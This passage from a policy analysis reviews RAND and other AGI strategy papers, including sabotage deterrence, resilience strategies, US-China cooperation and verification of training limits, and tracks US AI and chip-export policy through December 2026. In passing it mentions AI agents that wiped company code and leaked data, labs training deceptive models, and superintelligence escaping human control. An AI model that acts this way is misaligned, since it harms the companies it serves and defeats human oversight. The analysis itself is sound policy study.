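Jackson gives examples of AI agents that have wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information. He also cites a 2026 survey by Deloitte, a consulting firm, in which almost a quarter of companies using AI reported at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. This is reasonable evidence that accidents will be common for some time. Perrow's theory is weaker support, because he meant that certain accidents are built into a system, not that they happen often.

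Jackson builds on political scientist Jeffrey Ding's distinction between a sprint to develop advanced AI and a marathon to put it to use. The winner of the sprint begins to receive benefits that build up over years, along with burdens that Jackson compares to buckets of stones the runner has to carry. A country that starts later with a lighter load could eventually overtake it.

How long that takes depends on the size of the head start and the difference in losses. Suppose both countries earn the same gross benefit each year, the leader starts *d* years earlier, and accidents cost the leader a share *L* of its benefit and the follower a smaller share *F*. The follower's total passes the leader's after

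*d* × (1 − *F*)/(*L* − *F*) years.

In an invented example, the leader has a two-year head start and loses 40%, while the follower loses 25%. The follower then catches up in ten years, or in 26 years if it loses 35%. Jackson writes that even a modest advantage in resilience could let the loser of the sprint pull ahead. This is consistent with the formula, but with a modest advantage, pulling ahead may take a very long time. If the leader can reinvest its early gains in better AI, the follower might never catch up. If accidents spread as AI does and the leader's losses grow each year, the follower could catch up much sooner.

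The argument depends most on the competition being a marathon. If one country reached AGI first and found one of Mitre's wonder weapons, the outcome would not depend on whose accidents did more damage over ten years. Jackson's strategy therefore works well if AI develops gradually, but it offers poor protection against a sudden military breakthrough.

It also has limits as a response to catastrophe. Jackson deliberately looks at the middle ground between radical abundance and human extinction. His four scenarios all assume large benefits and vary only the harm. In earlier work, he and his colleague David Frelinger described incidents costing millions to billions of dollars, all well short of a national catastrophe. Within that middle ground, a country can gain an advantage by coping better than its rivals, but it would gain none by surviving slightly longer than them in an extinction.

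Matheny told Congress in 2023 that safety would protect the American lead, but he was thinking mainly of standards and tests for AI developers. Jackson is more interested in how everyone else uses AI. He draws on civil defense and the terrorism preparedness that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and suggests an AI version of the campaign that asks the public to report anything suspicious. Cities, companies and individuals can do much of this without waiting for a national AI policy.

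Most of these measures belong in the first group of the four-way test, as do the backup systems that players wanted in the Robot Insurgency exercise. But the cities and companies that adopt these measures can do little about a developer that trains a deceptive model, so Jackson's approach complements safety work in the labs but does not replace it.

### Why threats of sabotage may not keep the peace

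Jackson assumes that rivals will mostly leave each other's AI alone, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on threats of sabotage. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues criticized MAIM soon after it was proposed, and Mazarr repeats their objections in his essay.

They doubt the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that spies could measure a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival was ready to strike might be able to prevent the strike. Most seriously, each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to act on ambiguous signs.

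The objection about targets applies more to bombing than to covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues also have in mind. A spy who corrupts one important training run doesn't have to hit hundreds of buildings. But Mazarr's point has become stronger as training has become more efficient. A single site the size of Huawei's in Horinger could train a near-frontier model in weeks, so an attacker would have to find and disable every site of that size, and keep doing so.

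A threat can be both unbelievable and dangerous if governments doubt it while things are calm, and so keep building AI, but might still carry it out in a panic. MAIM would then both fail as a deterrent and make war more likely. Root's game-theory result, in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, is another reason to worry that countries would go beyond threats.

Mazarr wants an arrangement closer to the one he thinks kept the peace in the Cold War. Each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack, partly because its missile submarines were hard to find, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. In his view, MAIM does the opposite by making attacks on the other side's program part of the system.

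His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

- The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and coordinate on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists making biological weapons.
- Washington learns as much as it can about Chinese AI, and about early signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It keeps investing so that no rival gets decisively ahead.
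- It makes American society and the AI industry much harder to disrupt, which Mazarr considers the most important element.

This is a more modest aim than Kahl and Mitre's. They want to win, while Mazarr would settle for rough equality.

He is relaxed about who leads because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for experiments and factories, and it might advance quickly in programming but slowly in biology. No country would then suddenly gain the power to dominate everyone else, so there would be no moment that justified a preventive war. He adds that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a similar view, with little fear of imminent defeat.

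The rest of the essay depends on this forecast. Mazarr accepts that leaders may believe in a sudden breakthrough even if none is coming, and that a real threshold would change the situation. A promise not to attack would be least reliable in that case. He concedes that there is too little trust for promises to work alone, so he relies heavily on resilience.

Mazarr's call for the United States to offer transparency about its intentions also conflicts with his suggestion that it hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it. If China did the same, each country would know less about the other's AI, although he wants both to know more. Missile submarines posed less of a problem, because each side could count them in port without knowing where they went on patrol. Inspectors would need something similar for AI chips, such as a reliable way to count a country's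 chips without learning where they are.

### Riding out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War and put stability ahead of victory. They see a serious danger to the United States itself in an all-out race driven by the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

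They recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. They explicitly do not propose a way to win the race or slow it down. The goal is to get through the arrival of AGI without a strategic disaster, however it unfolds, and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterward.

The appeal of preparation is clearest in the game-theory model from Abraham and colleagues, in which a smaller gap between winning and losing weakens the incentive to race. If the United States could live safely with a Chinese AGI, it would lose less by coming second, and China would have less to gain by coming first. Weak security at AI labs has a similar effect, but unlike preparation, it puts dangerous models in more hands.

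A country might also be able to do this alone. The United States can protect power stations and data centers without China's cooperation, which Mazarr's mutual promises require.

Still, the plan may depend on the race more than it seems to. If only a very capable AI can find and repair software flaws as fast as another AI can exploit them, the defender has to stay close to the frontier. The United States would then need most of the chips, models and engineers it would need to win. Beijing might also struggle to tell defensive from offensive research, since a tool that finds flaws in American networks will find them in Chinese ones too.

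Frelinger and Mueller's approach seems best suited to preventing war. It could also limit the damage from misuse, if the same defenses stop terrorists. The approach is harder to apply to loss of control, because an American company could lose control of its own model even if China did nothing. Resilience might help contain the consequences, but someone who mainly fears a superintelligence escaping human control would want to influence the pace of development, which this strategy does not try to do.

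### Where American and Chinese interests meet

In August 2025, Michael Chase and William Marcellino revisited the five hard problems and asked where the United States and China were likely to clash, compete or cooperate. In their introduction, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, they link the danger of conflict to wonder weapons and changes in the balance of power. But they argue that both countries will want to avoid a war started by a misunderstanding, and that neither can deal alone with rogue groups that make new weapons of mass destruction or with autonomous agents that set off a crisis.

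The United States and China share an interest in preventing catastrophe, even though their interests diverge on the problems that worry people about China. This is encouraging because it suggests that Washington could cooperate with Beijing on misuse, loss of control and accidental war while still competing elsewhere.

In practice, the two sets of problems involve the same models. Suppose an American company discovers that its newest model will help design a pathogen if a user phrases the request in a certain way. Warning Beijing might help Chinese developers fix the same flaw in their own models, but it would also reveal something about what the American model can do, and perhaps how to misuse it. Chase and Marcellino's case is strongest for exchanges that reveal little, such as an agreement on whom to call when an AI agent starts attacking networks in both countries.

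They don't expect cooperation to happen by itself. In its newsletter, RAND quotes their call for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort", which they want to begin immediately. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, this effort would use expert working groups, small steps to build confidence, and "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials take part alongside outside experts without formally negotiating.

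Diplomacy did begin, but slowly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that the results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing included a discussion about AI safety. It also warns that mistrust is only part of the difficulty. If neither government has agencies that can test models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". American agencies also get new leaders whenever the administration changes. This adds usefully to Chase and Marcellino's argument, since two countries can share an interest and still lack anyone with the authority to act on it.

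Another RAND paper treats cooperation as something to prepare for even if it is unlikely for now. Its premise is that keeping open the option of working with China later serves American interests, according to *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page about the paper.

The argument is similar to the one for buying insurance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crisis has a 10% chance of making both governments want an agreement, and that a plan drawn up in advance would make that agreement worth 30 units more, perhaps because it would take effect before the damage had spread. The plan is then worth 3 units today, so it makes sense to prepare it if doing so takes less than that. Someone who thinks cooperation with China is very unlikely can still accept this argument, which makes it easier to defend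 in Washington than a call for immediate talks.

But an option can disappear while officials are planning how to use it, and a contingency plan is much less useful if other policies are removing what it relies on. For instance, if China replaces American chips with its own, Washington loses one way to monitor an agreement.

### What an agreement would have to verify

The kinds of cooperation in these papers need very different amounts of verification. A hotline needs almost none, because each side can tell whether the other answers. Sharing incident reports requires some trust, since either country could hide its worst accidents, but a partial report may still be helpful. A limit on training needs much more verification, because one country could gain a great deal by secretly breaking it.

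A large part of the difficulty is that secret training runs can be too short to catch. If inspectors had a 10% chance each month of discovering a run, they would catch one that lasted a year about 72% of the time, but one that lasted 36 days only about 12% of the time. A large Chinese site would need roughly 36 days for 10^26 operations. Better algorithms will shorten such runs further, so inspectors will have to get better at detection just to catch the same share of them.

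This favors continuous monitoring, such as with the chip-based devices that Kulp and others have studied, over occasional visits. It also favors starting early. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that RAND's AGI initiative and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, predicts that the race will intensify as AGI gets closer. If so, the two governments will become less willing to let inspectors in as the need for inspections grows.

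### Looking for common ground

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile people with competing views. They argue that before humanity can enjoy the benefits of AI, it needs a way for humans and AI to coexist that leaves people with meaningful control over their lives. It also needs a global security architecture, by which they mean arrangements that keep rivals stable enough to make such coexistence possible.

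They call these prerequisites interdependent, which would mean that people who care about national security and people who fear loss of control need each other's work. Countries that expect to go to war will not take the time to work out how to live with powerful AI, so preventing catastrophe requires international stability. And a stable balance between Washington and Beijing would achieve little if both had handed their decisions to machines they could not control.

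Yuan (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, introduced a Chinese translation of the paper for a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai. Yuan singled out the claim that both countries have an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed", and called this shared interest a limited but meaningful basis for cooperation.

The appeal to self-determination is a limited basis for cooperation, mainly because each government can see the other as the threat. A Chinese official could say that American chip controls are an attempt to decide China's future in Washington, and an American official could say that a Chinese AGI would do the same to the United States. Both could agree with the sentence Yuan quotes and still keep racing. The appeal works better for loss of control, since an AI that obeyed nobody would take self-determination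 away from both countries.

The phrase also doesn't distinguish a country's freedom from its people's. A government could use AI to keep firm control of its own future while leaving its citizens little control of theirs. Yuan concluded that RAND's authors were offering a prescription for "a shared future for humanity", which closely resembles a slogan of Chinese diplomacy. Agreement this general may help start a conversation, but neither government can use it to decide which chips to sell or which models to hold back.

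### Chip controls and the US lead

The table compares the positions of these authors on the policy that RAND's earlier work had emphasized most.

| Work | US lead | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mitre, testimony | Being first might bring a decisive weapon, but adoption may matter more | Not mentioned |
| Kahl and Mitre | Protect the lead in models and catch up in adoption | Enforce strictly |
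| Jackson | A country could lose the sprint to AGI and still come out ahead | Not mentioned in the key takeaways |
| Mazarr | Avoid falling decisively behind | No recommendation |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Prepare for AGI whoever gets it first | Not mentioned in the abstract |
| Predd and colleagues | Not mentioned in the abstract | Not mentioned in the abstract |

Only Kahl and Mitre clearly support the controls. The last two rows are weak evidence, because an abstract can leave out something that the paper discusses at length. Mazarr's silence is more significant, because the strategy he criticizes has three parts, one of which is to stop the uncontrolled spread of AI capabilities such as advanced chips. He replaces the strategy's central threats of sabotage but doesn't say whether to keep the limits on chips.

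The authors who care least about winning would probably have to judge the controls by their effect on stability. The controls could help the United States get through the race safely by keeping China from a sudden breakthrough, or they could undermine the reassurance Mazarr recommends by convincing Chinese leaders that Washington wants permanent superiority. It would help to know which he believes, since either would affect his argument.

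Kahl has become more specific about which lead matters, writing in a later Foreign Affairs article that the most significant American advantage is now in compute, not models. That advantage depends more directly on export controls than an advantage in models does, because China can copy a method but has to buy or build a chip. This strengthens the case for keeping the controls, which makes it harder to use chips as a bargaining tool.

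Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from both countries regularly discuss how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models, and that any talks on export controls proceed separately. That way, neither side would have to give something up in return for the other's help. The outside think tank CNAS (2026) takes a compatible view, that policymakers cannot resolve the tension between rivalry and coordination and will have to manage it.

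Separation should work for sharing information about dangerous behavior in models, because that does not depend on how many chips each side owns. It would be hard to maintain if the talks moved on to limits that each country could verify. Negotiators would then have to discuss how many chips China has, where they came from and what devices they contain. Chinese officials would have an obvious reason to ask why they should open their data centers to a country that refuses to sell them the equipment.

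## The policy record: which recommendations were adopted and which were dropped

Most of RAND's strategy papers are too recent to have had much effect on policy, but Washington has had more than three years to act on the proposals Matheny and Alstott made to Congress in 2023. The table shows what had happened to six of them by the first week of December 2026.

| 2023 proposal | Legal instrument | State in early December 2026 |
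|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs and clusters | Executive Order 14110, October 30, 2023; draft Commerce rule, September 2024 | Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | The same order; draft Commerce rule, January 2024; new rule, November 19, 2026 | In force, but only for customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo |
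| Safety testing before release | The same order; Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | Voluntary |
| Protection of model weights | The same order; AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Commerce removed its control on weights on November 19, 2026 |
| Chip export controls | Commerce rules since October 2022 | In force, with H200 sales to China possible case by case |
| Controls built into chips | Chip Security Act, introduced May 2025 | Not yet law, but likely to join the annual defense bill |

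The US government has dropped or made voluntary most of the proposals that would have imposed requirements on American developers. It has kept the proposed limits on China's access to computing power, with some reversals.

### The October 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI came closest to adopting the whole list. It used the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested in April, to make developers report any training run above 10^26 operations, their measures for protecting the weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. This lower threshold was set because of the risk of engineered pathogens, a reason that didn't depend on China having an AI industry.

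Owners also had to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, ten times the size Alstott had proposed.

The order was weaker than what Alstott proposed in his testimony in another way. He wanted the government to be able to hold back an unsafe model, but the order only let officials see the test results. It required developers to describe their security but not to meet any standard.

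RAND staff helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, though accounts differ on how much. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told RAND's president, Jason Matheny, in a letter that RAND had apparently had an "outsized role" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a Politico report that a senior RAND scientist and others had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety and security. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

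Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, but it did not include the power to hold back a model. The threshold of 10^26 operations, which Matheny and Alstott had both proposed, is better evidence of RAND's influence. It isn't conclusive, because RAND and the White House could have taken the number from the same people.

Others had urged much the same measures. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect unreleased weights. Trump had ordered in January 2021 that cloud providers be made to identify their foreign customers, in order to hinder foreign hackers. RAND probably had more effect on the 2023 order's wording and thresholds than on the choice of measures, though this can't be tested.

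RAND's influence on the chip controls is harder to establish. Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Commerce Department tightened the controls that same month. But a leader has reason to tell his staff that their work mattered, and officials could already see from Nvidia's modified chips what needed fixing.

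The original controls of October 2022 were shaped more by people in government. Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown center Matheny had founded. Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects of the controls, according to the Washington Examiner. The Examiner also cautions that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared funder is not proof that the funder gave instructions. Buchanan said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

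### Testing after the revocation

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Cruz had made a similar argument in his letter, calling the government's safety standards "woke". Congress had never put the reporting requirement into a statute, so Trump could cancel it without new legislation.

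Despite its title, *Winning the Race*, the new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 keeps several items from the 2023 list. It recommends government evaluation of leading models for national security risks, screening of people who order synthetic DNA, better protection of American AI against theft, and research on how to control AI systems. It also recommends exploring location checks for advanced chips. The plan does not bind companies, and the evaluations depend on their consent. The Commerce Department center that carries them out was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Soon after the name change, it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

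Pentagon contracts offered a firmer way to require security. The defense act that Trump signed in December 2025 directs the Pentagon to write physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems it buys, which is close to what Matheny proposed in April 2023. The requirements apply only to companies that want to sell to the Pentagon.

In spring 2026 the White House briefly considered going much further. Fortune (2026) reported on May 7 that Trump's team was close to adopting many of Biden's AI policies, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a "brief flirtation" with licensing the most powerful models. By late May the White House had a draft order that disclaimed any mandatory authority (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Some in the industry still objected. Trump withdrew the draft shortly before the signing ceremony, after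 speaking to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted", according to Tech Policy Press.

Trump signed a version of the executive order on June 2. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that it is on its face a cybersecurity measure. Agencies must strengthen their own systems, evaluate advanced cyber capabilities and set up a clearinghouse for information about vulnerabilities. AI companies can choose to share their most advanced models with the government. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes Sacks as saying that the order "expressly forbids" any new licensing, preclearance or permitting regime, so Alstott's proposal for a government veto now contradicts federal policy.

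### Model weights and cloud customers

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was the most direct federal attempt to control model weights. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. Companies would also have needed a license to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless they had already published them. The weight license would have done little by itself to prevent theft, because thieves would have ignored it, but it would have given the federal government a say in where companies could keep copies of their best models abroad, and how securely.

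Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after companies and allied governments protested. It formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on weights, on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Fear of Chinese theft and fear of terrorists are both reasons to protect weights, but the control was part of a chip licensing system that had many opponents for other reasons.

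The rule that rescinded it revived customer checks in a narrower form. A supplier now needs a license to provide advanced chips to any data center in the world that it knows will rent a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, five countries through which Commerce thinks chips reach China. Some American-owned buyers are exempt.

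"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the chip controls use. An H100 has about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of that size would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Matheny and Alstott had in mind, but only if they are Chinese. It would not cover terrorists who rented the same chips through a front company in Canada.

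The threshold also leaves a gap for Chinese customers, because it applies only to one data center or to several that are networked to work as a whole. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected centers. Members of an Institute for Security and Technology working group had already noted in February that regulators might have to set the threshold ten times lower if customers could split a job across about ten clusters. Spotting such customers would mean comparing accounts across providers, which would also expose ordinary researchers and startups to more monitoring.

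RAND's influence on the remote-access rule is impossible to trace. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

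### H200 sales and the 2026 bills

The restrictions on chip sales have changed several times. In April 2025 the administration restricted Nvidia's H20, as Lin and Heim had urged two months earlier, but it reversed that decision in July. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful. The Commerce Department put this into a rule on January 13, 2026, which replaced a presumption that it would refuse licenses with case-by-case review.

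According to the Institute for Security and Technology, sellers must certify that exports will not delay American orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. They must also identify everyone who will use the chips, including people who will use them over the internet. The chips pass through a laboratory in the United States so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff.

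These conditions protect American supply, raise money and screen out military and blacklisted users. Washington was willing to sell the chips after all, but it did not ask Chinese developers for any safety measures in return, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities or securing the models' weights.

Buyers in China may have bought fewer chips than the rule allowed. Beijing approved only some imports and reportedly made some buyers purchase Chinese chips as well. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under license by December.

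Congress has moved toward tighter limits, in four bills.

| Bill | Main provisions | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of chips in the class of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; covers remote access | Cleared to join the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | Cleared to join the defense bill |
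| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines; gives those governments 150 days to align their own rules | Cleared to join the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Brings cloud access to chips under export control law | The House passed it by February 2026 |

The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Beijing had already denounced the plan to add the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The Trump administration was not keen either. On November 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

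Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed. He signaled his support for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, had got almost as far a year earlier, but Nvidia's lobbying and the White House's support for the company kept it out of the defense bill.

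Scott gave his approval just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to his committee. Senators asked Huang about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to a Singapore company called Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with a former executive there. Huang said he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). RAND's analysts had argued for tighter controls for years, but this scandal more likely explains the bills' progress in the final weeks.

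### On-chip measures

The Chip Security Act is the closest Congress has come to the on-chip controls that Matheny proposed and that Kulp and colleagues studied. The strictest version would require a chip to reply to signals from a server whose location is known. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives four milliseconds after the server sends its signal proves that the chip is within 400 kilometers. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer unless someone has copied the chip's secret key.

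In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called such mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to install tracking software.

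The requirement could be weaker than the debate about it implies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the text that a House committee approved in March. The bill would give Commerce a year to impose the requirement and would allow periodic inspections instead of a device on the chip. Rehman points out that owners could move smuggled chips before an inspection they knew was coming.

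The bill covers only exported chips and deals with where they are, not how they are used. It leaves out the licenses and limits on cluster size proposed in the RAND paper. Congress has therefore chosen the version that suits competition with China rather than an agreement with it. CNAS was making a similar case for such controls by 2024, so the bill is poor evidence of RAND's influence in particular.

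### Whether the China argument carried safety into law

People worried about catastrophic AI risk had some reason to hope that Congress would accept safety measures as part of a policy toward China. Biden's power to demand safety reports came from a national defense law, and concern about China revived customer checks after the original draft rule stalled. But the revived version leaves out customers from most of the world, and the safety reports ended when Biden left office.

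Senator Elizabeth Warren's opening statement to Huang suggests why the China argument did not help more. Warren wants to rein in AI development, but she set that aside, saying that "no matter your view of AI regulation generally", Americans agree that the Chinese military should not use American AI against them (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott, a Republican, told the same hearing that there would be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence. The two can agree on chips because the chip bills do not require them to agree on regulation. That makes the bills easier to pass, but voting for them gives a senator no new reason to support safety tests for American models.

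Legislators have also passed safety rules without relying on the argument about competition with China. A September 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

Some opponents of regulation think the China argument was a pretext. In 2025 Nvidia dismissed the Diffusion Rule as doomers' science fiction, even though much of the official case for the rule was about China. Cruz, by contrast, said talk of safety was a cover for censorship and for protecting established AI companies.

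The accusation about China does not fit Matheny well, since he had named both concerns as priorities before ChatGPT made either one popular in Congress. Critics could point out that he gave two committees different reasons in 2023, but that doesn't show that he disbelieved either of them. The measures are a better guide than anyone's motives. A chip ban valued only as a step toward regulating American developers would have achieved little so far.

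### Whether only the race is left

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the opposite criticism. It argues that an early concern with preventing misuse of AI in general "morphed" in 2021 and 2022 into a focus on China, and that people who had wanted to control computing power for safety ended up supporting containment. The essay blames containment for blocking an international safety regime and raising the risk of war over Taiwan. It names the Georgetown center, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy as part of this shift. The criticism applies to RAND indirectly, through Matheny and the funding.

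The essay is right that the tool came first and that its main target became China. But officials justified the October 2022 controls mainly by citing China's military modernization, so many of them may have adopted the tool without sharing the original worry. The clearer shift at RAND came later, when Heim's 2025 commentaries defended the controls without using Matheny's argument about catastrophic weapons.

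Federal safety rules and chip controls both became weaker in 2025, whereas chip controls should have grown stricter if the race with China had pushed safety out of federal policy. Trump revoked the executive order in January, Commerce gave up on the Diffusion Rule in May, and the administration allowed sales of the H20 in July and the H200 in December. Both recovered a little in 2026, with the June order on AI security and the November rule on remote access.

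Industry's influence explains this pattern better. Technology executives persuaded Trump to withdraw the May draft order, and Nvidia's lobbying helped defeat the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million fighting his bill. The companies could also cite competition with China to argue for their own interests. It was a reason to ban H200 sales, but also a reason to allow them, because one official aim of the sales was to keep Chinese companies using American chips.

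Federal AI policy under Trump therefore still addresses catastrophic risk as well as the race with China, but almost all of its binding rules concern the race. Fear of China has led to export restrictions with legal penalties, while fear of catastrophe has led to voluntary tests, research and a plan.

Asked about the executive order, RAND's spokesperson played down RAND's role, which doesn't address the Cairo Review's criticism. Heim and Huang come closer to a reply by calling for institutions to deal with AI risks alongside the chip controls. Washington has one such institution, the Commerce Department's testing center, but developers can decline to give it their models.
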